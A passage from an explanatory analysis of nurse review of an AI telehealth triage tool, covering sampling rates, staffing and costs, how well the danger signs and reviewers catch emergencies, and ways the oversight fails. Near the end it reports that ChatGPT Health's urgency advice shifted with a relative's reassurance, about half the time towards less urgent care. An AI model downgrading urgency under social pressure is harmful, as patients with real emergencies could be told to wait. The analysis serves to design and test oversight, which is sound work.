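| Random 28% of all contacts | 168 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Every contact | 600 | 6 | 5.4 |

With the same number of reviews, the combined rule catches three times as many emergencies as random sampling. The 48 random reviews a day catch only about one emergency every 11 days, but they let nurses find emergencies that the danger signs miss. Over 30 days, nurses would review 1,440 randomly chosen contacts and find about three emergencies. If they found ten, the list of danger signs would need urgent revision.

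#### Staff and cost

At five minutes each, 168 reviews take 14 hours of nurses' time a day, or about two eight-hour shifts. At $15 per review, they cost $2,520, or roughly $550 for each emergency stopped. But patients don't arrive evenly through the day. If 30 of the contacts with danger signs come in between 8 and 9 a.m., reviewing those alone takes two and a half hours of nurses' time, so the service needs at least three nurses for that hour. It also needs someone on duty at 3 a.m., even if only two contacts come in.

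With too few nurses, the default would send many patients without an emergency for urgent examination. If 10% of the contacts with danger signs pass the 15-minute limit, 12 patients a day will get an urgent examination, and on most days at most one of them will be an emergency. If half pass the limit, 60 patients a day will get one, enough to crowd a small emergency department. The service should publish how often the default applies and, if that is too often, use the AI only during hours when it has enough nurses.

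Only 10% of the other 480 contacts are checked because nurses are in short supply. If missing an emergency costs $50,000, as in the earlier examples, reviewing one of these contacts costs $15 and prevents an average loss of about $94. A service with enough nurses should therefore check all 600 contacts. The additional 432 reviews would take 36 nursing hours a day and catch about 0.8 more emergencies, or one for every 44 hours. A service with few nurses might save more lives by using those hours for bedside care.

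#### Where the rule would fail

The result depends most on how well the danger signs pick out emergencies. If the signs flag only three of the six emergencies, the combined rule stops about three. If they are as weak as the diabetes drugs were in the Californian data, it stops about 1.9, barely more than random sampling does. A service can't know how good its list of danger signs is until it has traced what happened to the patients it told to wait, for example by matching its records with hospital admissions over the next three days.

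A 90% detection rate is also optimistic. Nurses in California recognised only 66% of critically ill patients, even though they could see and examine them. At that rate, the rule catches about 3.4 of the six emergencies. A reviewer who has already seen the AI's "non-urgent" label may do worse, so the service should hide the label at first and test reviewers with planted emergency cases.

Reviewers will also upgrade patients who could have waited. If they upgraded 5% of the non-emergencies they saw, they would send about eight extra patients a day to urgent care. If they over-triaged as often as the Californian nurses, they would send about 47, or ten for each emergency they caught. A nurse who hears about every missed emergency but never about an unnecessary upgrade will gradually over-triage more, so the service should report both to its reviewers.

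The danger-sign questions can also fail when patients play down their symptoms. In cases where two urgency levels were both reasonable, ChatGPT Health's recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when a friend or relative offered reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. The changes went in both directions, with about half towards less urgent care. A nurse who reads only the patient's typed answers may be misled in the same way. Phoning the patient would help, because the nurse could hear whether they were struggling to breathe, but each call would probably take longer than the five minutes assumed here.
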